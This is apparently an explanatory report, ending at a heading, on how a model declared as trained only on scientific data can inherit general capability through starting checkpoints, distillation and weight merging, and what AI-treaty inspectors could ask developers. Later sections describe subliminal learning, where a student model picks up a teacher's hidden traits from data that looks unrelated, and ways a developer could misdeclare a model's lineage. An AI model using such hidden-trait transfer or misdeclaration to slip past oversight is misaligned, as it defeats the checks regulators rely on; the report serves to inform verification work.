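# How a model declared as trained only on scientific data can inherit general capability: starting weights, distillation and merging

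## What a science-data exemption would allow, and what it leaves unexamined

In the past few years, campaigners, researchers and legislators have drafted rules that would halt or slow the training of the most powerful AI systems. Several of them want to spare narrow systems that do one scientific or medical job, such as predicting the shape of a protein or looking for tumors in a scan. The rules must then distinguish these systems from a *general model*, which is trained on broad text, code or images and can do many unrelated tasks. One way to do this is with a *data-domain exemption*, which would permit otherwise banned or restricted training if the training data came only from listed fields, such as protein sequences or weather records. To get the exemption, a developer would declare that its model had learned from nothing else, and this *declared model* would then escape some or all of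 the limits.

A declaration that a model was trained only on scientific data normally describes the *final run*, the last training run before the developer declares the model. A model can meet the data test in that run and still carry general capability from an earlier run or from another model.

### Weights, training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called *weights*, and large models have billions of them. During training, software feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies them gets the model's abilities without needing the data it was trained on.

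A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training. Developers save checkpoints routinely so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. The same company, or a stranger who downloaded the checkpoint, can also start new training from it years later. The *initialization* of a *training run* is the set of weights it starts from. These weights are either random numbers, in which case the model begins with no learned ability, or an existing checkpoint.

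The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*. For the networks behind language models, and for many that process protein or DNA sequences, a standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens processed during training. Tokens are small units of data, such as word fragments, amino acids or letters of DNA. For each token, computing the network's output takes 2 operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. D counts repeated data each time the model processes it, and if a network uses only some of its weights on each token, N counts only those. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

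The estimate covers one training run at a time. Suppose a developer takes a general model with 7 billion parameters, already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and trains it further on 100 billion tokens of protein sequence. The protein run uses about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The text run used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, some 150 times as much, but the estimate for the protein run includes none of it.

### Three routes from a general model

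A developer can start the final training run from a general model's checkpoint instead of random weights. Training on scientific data then adjusts weights that already hold what the general model learned from text, code or images.

A developer can use distillation, which trains the declared model (the student) on the outputs of a general model (the teacher). If those outputs are scientific material, such as annotated sequences or worked solutions, the data inventory may list only science while the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities.

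After the final training run, a developer can merge the science model with a general model by computing new weights from the weights of both, for example by averaging them. Merging can be done without any training data, so an honest and complete data inventory would have no entry for it.

A model's *ancestors* are all the models whose weights or outputs went into it, back to random initialization, and together they form its *lineage*.

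### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed draft of a halt. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and contains a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. People could keep using existing AI. A Coalition Technical Body would administer the limits under an Executive Council, whose first two members would be the two lead countries.

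The limits are based on compute, measured in FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it, so they use compute as the available proxy. Their Article IV sets the following three thresholds.

| Size of the run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight | No approval or oversight |
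| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Advance report, approval, monitoring | Advance report, approval, monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval, monitoring | Ban |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Ban |

The ban for new models starts slightly below the state of the art of mid-2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese general model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week. In the monitored band, developers would have to hand over code and data, as well as checkpoints on request. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each run in writing.

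The draft does not regulate training runs below 10^22 FLOP, whatever their data or starting weights, so they need no exemption. By the estimate above, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model of 7 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens. A developer could download an open general model of that size and train it on slightly less genetic data than that without declaring anything. A science exemption would matter only for larger runs, which some scientific models require. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 9 trillion DNA letters. Its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the level at which the MIRI ban begins.

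The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods, and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among its examples. Distillation fits this definition because the student model's weights change through ordinary training. Plain averaging of two finished sets of weights fits less clearly. It changes the parameters but doesn't search for better ones, and it takes far fewer operations than any of the thresholds.

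The same article defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", and pre-training as the first large-scale optimization of the parameters. It extends the term post-training to "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force", which covers models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and expect the weights of many such models to be openly available. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using those weights, but feasible to stop large modifications to them, so they cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP.

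Under the clause, a developer who trains a protein model from random weights may, with approval, use up to 10^24 FLOP. If the developer instead trains a general checkpoint from 2025 on the same data, the limit drops to 10^23 FLOP. The legal limit therefore depends on the model's starting weights, which a list of training data does not include.

Article IV also lets the Coalition Technical Body authorize carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that its Director-General deems safe, as long as no member of the Executive Council vetoes them. A carve-out can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under oversight, or it can create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a version of the draft on the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same thresholds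 but requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for each carve-out. It also treats a reported run as approved after 30 days without a decision, unless the authority gives notice that it needs longer.

Neither version's carve-out clause mentions the separate cap on post-training. Read literally, a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could cover a post-training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which the first paragraph of the same article bans. Anyone adding a scientific carve-out to this draft would have to decide which provision prevails.

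### Activity, capability, purpose or data

The MIRI carve-outs are defined by activity, which may not reflect how narrow a model's training data are. A chatbot that answers doctors' questions is medical technology, though it probably learned from much of the public internet. A model trained only on the crystal structures of metals is about as narrow as a model can be, but it falls under none of the activities the clause names. Training data are one criterion the Coalition Technical Body could adopt for a scientific carve-out, though the draft does not adopt it.

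The criterion has a plausible engineering rationale. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on designing deliberately specialized language models, argues that developers should decide what to exclude from training and select data by domain as well as quality. An inspector can also examine the data before a run begins, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. But expecting narrow data to produce a narrow model assumes that the model has no other source of ability. If it starts from random weights, has no general teacher and is not later merged, leaving out text and code withholds the most direct material for learning general skills. Excluding them from the final run has much less effect if the model has already learned from them.

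The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a different limit for a halt. It wants to stop the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their developers can guarantee safety. A system falls under the halt if it has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. PauseAI says it does not target narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, but it offers no test of narrowness. It also wants an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, and suggests 1 billion parameters. This requirement does not distinguish between general and narrow models, so a large protein model might still need permission.

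Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules. It has not become law. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of hopes for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by capability, and one definition covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks. This wording could cover a science model descended from a general one, if the model shows no such abilities when inspected but could regain them with a little further training.

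The bill would also outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, as Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains. According to Roll Call, one of these traits is the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model trained only on viral genomes might conceivably have that capacity, and under a capability test like this, its science-only training would not exempt it.

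The EU's AI Act exempts models and systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act does not define this phrase. The exemption depends on what a model or system is for, not on its training data.

One past rule depended on the domain of the data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that develop powerful models. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained using "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025,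 as the law firm Wiley reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

The 2023 order is a precedent for sorting models by data domain, but it subjected models trained on biological data to more scrutiny, whereas an exemption would subject scientific models to less. The order also didn't define "primarily", which is ambiguous for any model with earlier training on other data. For example, if a model learned from 10 trillion tokens of text and then from 1 trillion tokens of protein sequence, biology makes up all of its final run but only about 9 percent of its whole training. A developer hoping to stay under the order's reporting threshold would have preferred to count the whole training. Under an exemption for scientific models, the same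 developer would prefer to count only the final run, and a rule based only on that run would allow it.

Suppose an inspector under the MIRI draft receives a declaration for a protein model. The run is to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and every file in the data inventory holds amino-acid sequences and their annotations. The inspector can read the whole inventory, find no general text or code, and still not know whether the network will start from random numbers or from a downloaded general model, which under this draft decides whether the run is lawful. The inspector may also be unable to tell from the inventory whether a general model wrote the annotations, and cannot tell from it whether the developer will release the weights exactly as they were when the run ended. Because the declaration describes only that run, the inspector has to ask where the weights came from and what happened to them afterwards.

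## Check which weights the training started from

Training from an existing checkpoint uses the same software and arithmetic as training from random weights. The two runs differ only in their starting weights.

### How starting weights survive a training run

Neural networks of this kind learn by gradient descent. At each step the software works out the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the error on the current examples would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a short way in the direction that reduces the error:

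w(t+1) = w(t) − η × g(t)

Here w(t) stands for the weights after t steps, g(t) for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number such as 0.0001. Adding up all T steps of a run gives

w(T) = w(0) − η × (g(0) + g(1) + … + g(T−1))

The finished weights are the starting weights, w(0), plus a sum of corrections. Most developers use refined versions of this rule that rescale the corrections, but these also add them to w(0). The corrections have to supply everything the model learns if w(0) is random, but only have to adapt existing capabilities if w(0) is a general model.

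A network with two weights shows why much of the starting model can remain unchanged after training on scientific data. Its output is w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, where x1 and x2 are features of the input, and its error is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. The gradient for w2 is then (output − correct answer) × x2. Suppose general training set w2 to 3, and x2 is always zero in the scientific data. The gradient for w2 is zero at every step, so w2 is still 3 when the scientific run ends.

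In large networks, though, the same weights serve many kinds of input, so training on proteins also disturbs what a model learned from text. Many developers also shrink all weights slightly at each training step, so unused weights decay toward zero over a long run. How much general capability survives has to be measured, and a later section covers how.

The structure that survives is often useful for the new task. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, studied this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small general model from Alibaba, and time series (sequences of measurements, such as hourly temperatures). They ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages through the unmodified model and fitted one linear formula that turned its internal state at each token into a number, so each passage became a curve. When they matched each curve to the closest of 10,000 real time series,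 the matches covered 686 different series. The same procedure with random weights covered only 54. The language model already contained patterns that resemble trends, repetitions and sudden jumps before any training on time series.

Roger and colleagues then trained the model to forecast. When training started from the general weights, the gradients for different time series pointed in similar directions from the first step, so an update that helped with one series tended to help with others. When it started from random weights, the gradients began to align only after 64 to 256 steps.

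### Full training, adapters and new vocabularies

In full further training, every weight can change. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a block of weights W, the model uses

W + B × A

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the addition holds 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The general model remains whole underneath, and anyone who removes the adapter gets it back. Earth Species Project's *NatureLM-audio*, a model for analyzing animal sounds, adds adapters of this kind to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model from Meta.

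A developer can also replace the vocabulary. A language model's embedding layer converts each token into a list of numbers, and its output layer converts the final internal state into a probability for each possible next token. A protein developer might replace both layers with new ones for the 20 standard amino acids and keep the inner layers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the embedding and output layers hold about 1 billion weights and the inner layers hold the other 7 billion. Such a model could no longer read or write English, but most of its weights would still come from a general model.

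Adapters and new outer layers normally start from random or zero values. If a developer trains only these and leaves the rest fixed, the statement "all the weights we trained started from random initialization" can be true even if the model contains a complete general model. The question therefore has to cover every weight the model uses when it runs, including those the final training run never changed.

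### An 8-billion-parameter example

Suppose a developer takes a general model with 8 billion parameters that has already trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Accurate Retrieval of Patient Information*, a medical evaluation study, gives these figures for Llama 3. The estimate from the previous section puts the compute at

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

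The developer then trains all the weights on 1 trillion tokens of protein and DNA sequence:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The scientific run takes 6.7% as much compute as the general one. Its data are 100% scientific, but 15 of the 16 trillion tokens across both runs are general.

The starting weights matter more if the developer wants a longer run. For a model of this size, the MIRI draft allows about 2.1 trillion tokens of further training on an existing model, but about 21 trillion for a new one. A developer with 5 trillion tokens of sequence data could therefore lawfully use all of them only if it started from random weights. If it started from a general model, it would have a motive to declare the weights random.

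### Starting weights of real scientific models

Developers of scientific models often start from general ones, and say so openly. *Speaking the Language of Science* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes LOGOS, a model built at Alibaba and Renmin University of China that comes close to what a data-domain exemption would cover. LOGOS represents proteins, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials as strings of tokens, and was trained on 44.87 billion such tokens. When the team mixed ordinary text into the training, more text led to worse drug-like molecules at all three model sizes they tested. Starting from a general model's weights helped, as the experiments below show. A developer who cares only about scientific performance may therefore start from a general model and train it only on scientific data, with no intention of evading a rule.

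*TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's Gemma-2 models to predict the properties of potential drugs. The *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card* (van Dijk Lab) lists Gemma-2 as the base of a model that reads gene activity in single cells, and *Teaching machines the language of biology* (van Dijk and Perozzi, 2025) explains that choice. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a general model from the French company Mistral became ether0. *Intern-S1* (Intern-S1 Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) describes a model that covers several sciences and was built on a much larger base.

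By contrast, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes DNA models such as Evo 2 as starting with pretraining on DNA, with no earlier phase on text. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* introduces Evo 1.5, which started from a checkpoint of another DNA model.

| Model and size | Starting weights | Data after that start | Developers' reason |
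|---|---|---|---|
| LOGOS, up to 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-8B for the largest version | 44.87 billion tokens of scientific sequences | Li and colleagues got better molecules from a general start |
| TxGemma, 2, 9 and 27 billion | Gemma-2 of the same sizes | 67 billion tokens of drug-development data, in 12 passes | Wang and colleagues wanted to connect chemistry, biology and clinical results in one model |
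| C2S-Scale, largest version 27 billion | Gemma-2 27B | Over 57 million human and mouse cells | van Dijk and Perozzi note that gene names, cell types and experimental notes are already text |
| ether0, 24 billion | Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 | 640,730 chemistry problems, plus worked reasoning | Narayanan and colleagues wanted to avoid extra pretraining on chemistry and use less data |
| Intern-S1, 241 billion, of which 28 billion are active per token | Qwen3-235B and an existing image encoder | 5 trillion tokens, over half scientific | The Intern-S1 Team wanted to save compute and concentrate on science |
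| Evo 2, 7 and 40 billion | No earlier model reported | About 9.3 trillion DNA letters | To learn the patterns of genomes from DNA sequence |
| Evo 1.5, 7 billion | Evo 1, a DNA model | 50% more pretraining on DNA | To extend Evo 1's pretraining |

The seven models in the table show that this practice extends across chemistry, drug development and cell biology, and from models of 2 billion parameters to one of 241 billion. They weren't chosen as a representative sample, so we can't infer from them what share of all scientific models start this way.

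A test that requires science-only data would exclude some of these models even if nobody checked their starting weights. Intern-S1 would fail because almost half of its training tokens come from outside science. The conversational versions of TxGemma would also fail, because Wang and colleagues trained them on a mixture that was 70% general instructions. LOGOS would pass if judged on its sequences. For C2S-Scale, ether0 and the predictive versions of TxGemma, the result would depend on how the test treats scientific material written in English, such as a question about whether a molecule can enter the brain.

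A compute threshold would also miss several of them. By the usual estimate, the scientific training of the largest LOGOS model took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and that of the 9-billion-parameter TxGemma about 4 × 10^21. Both are below the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22, and the 27-billion-parameter TxGemma is just above it, at 1.1 × 10^22. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* reports that the larger TxGemma's base, Gemma-2-27B, was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, which implies 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than 190 times the compute of the scientific run, and twice the level at which the draft bans new models.

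### What a general start contributes to the scientific task

To isolate the effect of starting weights, researchers train the same network on the same scientific data twice, once from a general checkpoint and once from random numbers. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3-0.6B on a drug-design task, in which the model proposes small molecules to fit a pocket on a protein. A docking program then estimated how tightly each molecule would bind, with lower scores meaning tighter binding. The team tried four starts:

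| Parts copied from the general model | Docking score |
|---|---|
| None | -6.91 |
| Embedding layer | -6.78 |
| Embedding layer and inner layers | -7.21 |
| Embedding, inner and output layers | -7.43 |

Copying only the embedding layer brought no benefit. Also copying the inner layers helped, even with a new output layer, and these runs learned faster and reached a lower training error. Starting from all of the general model's weights improved the score by 0.52 over starting from random weights, while the finished LOGOS models improved by only 0.12 between the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. Li and colleagues give one score for each set of starting weights and no range, so small differences, such as the slightly worse score from copying only the embedding layer, may be noise.

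Time-series forecasting has produced a longer dispute. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting? (2024)* tested CALF, a forecasting method built on a pretrained language model, with general and random starting weights, each with and without further training on time series. Random weights with further training did better than the general weights, and the paper concluded that pretraining on language was unnecessary for this task.

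*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (Riachi, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with T5, a family of language models from Google. The study used three model sizes, from 60 to 770 million parameters, three ways of feeding in the time-series data, and three random seeds for each setting. Starting from T5's trained weights gave lower error than starting from random weights in almost every case, including when new input layers replaced the original ones. Models that started from random weights stopped improving early while the others continued to improve, so the gap never closed. However, a version of T5 with extra training in following instructions did worse than random weights for the first 6 million time-series tokens before it overtook them.

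*Context-Alignment* (2025) replaced increasing shares of the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with random numbers. The forecasting error of its method rose as the random share grew.

*Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tested two ways of connecting a language model to the numerical data. With one of them, general weights beat random weights on all ten datasets from familiar sources and all seven from new ones. But a version with no language model had a lower error than the one with general weights on four of the ten familiar datasets. With this design, a randomly initialized language model was worse than none, so a comparison with random weights can make general weights look more valuable than they are.

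Roger and colleagues measured how much less training a model needs when it starts from a general model's weights instead of random ones. When every weight could change, the random start needed 6.8 times as many steps to match the general one. They then limited what could change in the general model and compared it with the same fully trained random start. The ratio was 5.2 when they trained only adapters in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the sequence, and 2.3 when they trained only the input and output layers and left the inner layers as language training had made them. These results come from one random seed, one base model and one collection of data. By step 4,096 the two starts had reached similar error, whereas the gap persisted in Riachi and colleagues' experiments.

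Roger and colleagues suggest that general weights help most when scientific data are scarce or differ from the data the model will later meet. That would explain part of the disagreement, and it fits results in cell biology. *Cell2Sentence*, by Levine, Rizvi and colleagues, reports that fine-tuned language models outperformed models trained only on cell data. Riachi and colleagues raise the possibility that general weights help only because the model has had more training in total. None of these experiments settles this, because none gave a model starting from random weights an equal amount of extra training on something other than language.

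The controlled comparisons with published numbers used models below 1 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the large runs for which a developer would need an exemption. They do show that a checker can't infer a model's starting weights from good scientific results. A model started from random weights may, with more training, match the accuracy of one started from a general model's weights, and the general weights may bring no gain.

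They also help show how a rule requiring random starts would affect developers. Some projects would need several times as much training, and others might never reach the same accuracy. The effect would vary, though. The 27-billion-parameter TxGemma beat the best specialist system on 26 of 66 drug-development tasks, and a specialist did as well or better on the other 40. Some of those specialists may also descend from general models, so the comparison only suggests that narrow methods remain competitive.

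### What to ask the developer

A checker should ask for the following:

- For each part of the finished model, including fixed layers, adapters and any image or audio encoder, whether its first values came from a random number generator or from a file.
- For each file, a copy, its cryptographic hash, its exact release name and the place where the developer obtained it.
- For the training run that produced each file, the same information again, back to random initialization.
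- For each random part, the seed, the code that generated the values, the software versions, and a hash of the weights before the first training step.

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight changes the hash. If the hash of the starting checkpoint matches one that Google or Alibaba has published for a general model, the checker knows which model it is. A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights are different, because saving the same weights in another number format also changes the hash, so the checker needs the file itself as well.

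The release name has to be exact because one family can include several checkpoints. The Intern-S1 Team, for example, compared base models with instruction-tuned versions and found that the instruction-tuned versions had an advantage only in coding. A checker who reads only "started from Qwen3" can't tell which of these skills the weights already had.

The starting checkpoint may itself derive from a general model. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM* (2025) describes a chemistry model built on Magistral Small, which Mistral built on its Mistral Small 3.1. A developer could train a general model on chemistry, save it as "chemistry base", and start the final run from there. Someone who checked only the immediate starting point would then find a scientific model. Starting from an existing checkpoint shouldn't by itself disqualify a model, though.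 Evo 1.5, for example, started from a checkpoint trained on DNA.

A seed is the number from which a random number generator produces its sequence. With the seed, the code and the same software, a checker can regenerate the initial weights and compare their hash with the one the developer supplied. Roger and colleagues, for example, published their seed, 420, and listed the software components it controlled. But a developer can generate random weights and never use them, so the checker also needs the training record, covered in a later section, to show that the run started from those weights.

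A developer could provide a genuine seed that belongs to an earlier run than the declared one. For example, they could start from random numbers, train on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, continue on protein sequences, and declare only the protein stage as the final run. The seed would be real and no outside model would be involved, but the protein stage would start from weights already trained on ordinary text. The checker should ask for the hash of the weights immediately before the first batch of scientific data and compare it with the hash of the weights that the seed produces.

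## Check whether a general model acted as teacher

A model that starts from random weights can still get much of its ability from a general model that wrote or scored its training material. The seed, the initial hash and the list of scientific files might not reveal this, even if they are all genuine.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

Distillation is most informative when the student can match all of the teacher's probabilities, and not only its final answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard method. The last layer of a classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, or logit, z. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

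q_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. For example, an image of a handwritten 2 might have a logit of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 0 for "7". If we ignore the other digits, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005% at temperature 1, and 70%, 21% and 9% at temperature 5. The higher temperature makes it much clearer that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

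The student then trains to minimize

L = (1 − λ) × τ² × H(p, q) + λ × H(y, q′)

In this formula, p stands for the teacher's probabilities at temperature τ, q for the student's at the same temperature, q′ for the student's at temperature 1, and y for the correct answer. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p_i log q_i. For a given p, it is smallest when q equals p. The factor τ² compensates for the weaker gradients that a high temperature produces. The weight λ sets how much the correct answers count, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when it was low. If λ is zero, the developer needs no correct answers and can use any input the teacher can process.

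For a language model, the developer computes this loss at every token over the whole vocabulary, which requires the teacher's weights or an interface that returns its probabilities. With an ordinary chat interface, the developer can instead collect text the teacher has generated and train the student to predict it token by token. The student then gets one sampled token at each position instead of thousands of probabilities. This is standard training on text files, so the training code would not look unusual to an inspector.

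In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave a student the first 64 tokens of ordinary documents and let it continue them. Training then moved the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at each position. *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which the prompts contain only chat formatting. A developer who used on-policy distillation on a protein model could list real protein fragments as the only data, because the teacher would have contributed only scores, which nobody needed to save.

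### A student that recognized 3s without training on any

Hinton and colleagues tested how much the training examples limit what a student model learns. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their teacher, a network with two layers of 1,200 units, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at temperature 20.

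Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student made 206 errors on the full test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognized about 87% of the threes even though its training images included none. Most of the errors occurred because the bias for "3", a constant added to that digit's logit, was much too low. Raising the bias by 3.5 reduced total errors to 109, only 14 of them on threes. The student then recognized 98.6% of the threes, though its errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95.

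The student had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. For every 2, 5 or 8, the teacher also gave a probability that the image was a 3, which varied with the shape of the strokes. In a harder test, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong, which fell to 13.2% after Hinton and colleagues lowered its biases for those two digits by 7.6.

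The researchers chose each correction to give the best result on the test images, so the corrections relied on knowledge of the missing digits. An inspector who tested only the uncorrected student would have greatly underestimated what it had learned.

The student could learn about 3s partly because it had an output for "3". A protein model whose output layer covers only the 20 standard amino acids cannot learn a teacher's probabilities for English words. One that keeps a general model's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can learn from the teacher's probability for every token, even when the input is a string of amino acids. A checker should therefore ask for the student's vocabulary as well as its training data.

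### Off-topic and random inputs

Students can learn from inputs even less related to the task. *The Augmented Image Prior* (2021) distilled image classifiers using altered versions of a single image. The students reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Distilling with the original training photographs gave 95.26% and 78.06%.

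*Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2019) copied language classifiers by sending them random sequences of words. On one task, the copy matched the original's answers 92.8% of the time. *Random Conditioning with Distillation for Data-Efficient Diffusion Model Compression* (2025) reports a similar result for models that generate images from descriptions. A student could learn to produce animals missing from its training images if the developers fed random descriptions to both models during distillation.

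Inputs can also be too distant to help. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) added outside images to the distillation data for an image classifier. Closely related images raised the student's accuracy from 61.94% to 71.36%, and bird photographs raised it to 67.02%, but handwritten digits could make it less accurate than using no outside images.

In all these experiments, the student learned the task its teacher already performed. A protein model distilled from a chatbot would have to acquire language or coding skills from outputs about proteins, which is a much less direct way to learn them.

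### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, and called this *subliminal learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the properly formatted number sequences and trained a second model on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model named owls much more often than it had before this training.

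In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student named cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. They also varied what the teacher wrote about. Random numbers transferred the preference most strongly (90.8%), followed by gibberish (63.1%) and answers to medical questions (34.3%). Restricting the data to one scientific field therefore weakened the effect, but the student still named cats at more than ten times the baseline rate.

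Reading the data wouldn't expose such a trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work that traced most of the transfer to a few positions where teachers with different traits would pick different tokens. Tang and colleagues found that the frequencies of the teacher's numbers also carried the trait in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. When they replaced the numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained.

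#### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared starting point matters. It assumes that the teacher and student start from identical weights, that the teacher has changed only slightly, and that the student takes one small training step toward the teacher's outputs. To a first approximation, that step cannot make the student worse at what the teacher had just learned, regardless of which inputs the developer chose.

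Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of it in symbols. Let Δw_T be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared start, and let J be the table of numbers that gives how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J × Δw_T. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

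δw_S = c × Jᵀ × J × Δw_T

where c is a positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results:

Δw_T · δw_S = c × |J × Δw_T|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves partly toward the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's change. If the teacher's change was a gradient step that lowered its error on some task, the student's step also lowers the error on that task or leaves it the same. If the starting weights differ, the difference between the two models' outputs no longer comes from Δw_T alone, so the argument fails.

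The proof covers one small step, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained the teacher only on its ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights and was trained only to match the three extra outputs on images of pure noise. It then classified real digits with 55.28% accuracy, averaged over 100 runs. On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When they removed that part of the update, accuracy fell to 10.14%, about the same as guessing.

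In a similar experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues got 75.16% accuracy with shared initial weights and 9.52% with different ones. The shared weights were random in both studies. A developer could therefore truthfully declare a random initialization even if a general model had started from the same weights. Some open projects publish the checkpoint from before their first training step, and a checker can compare the declared model's initial weights with these checkpoints.

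#### Transfer between different models

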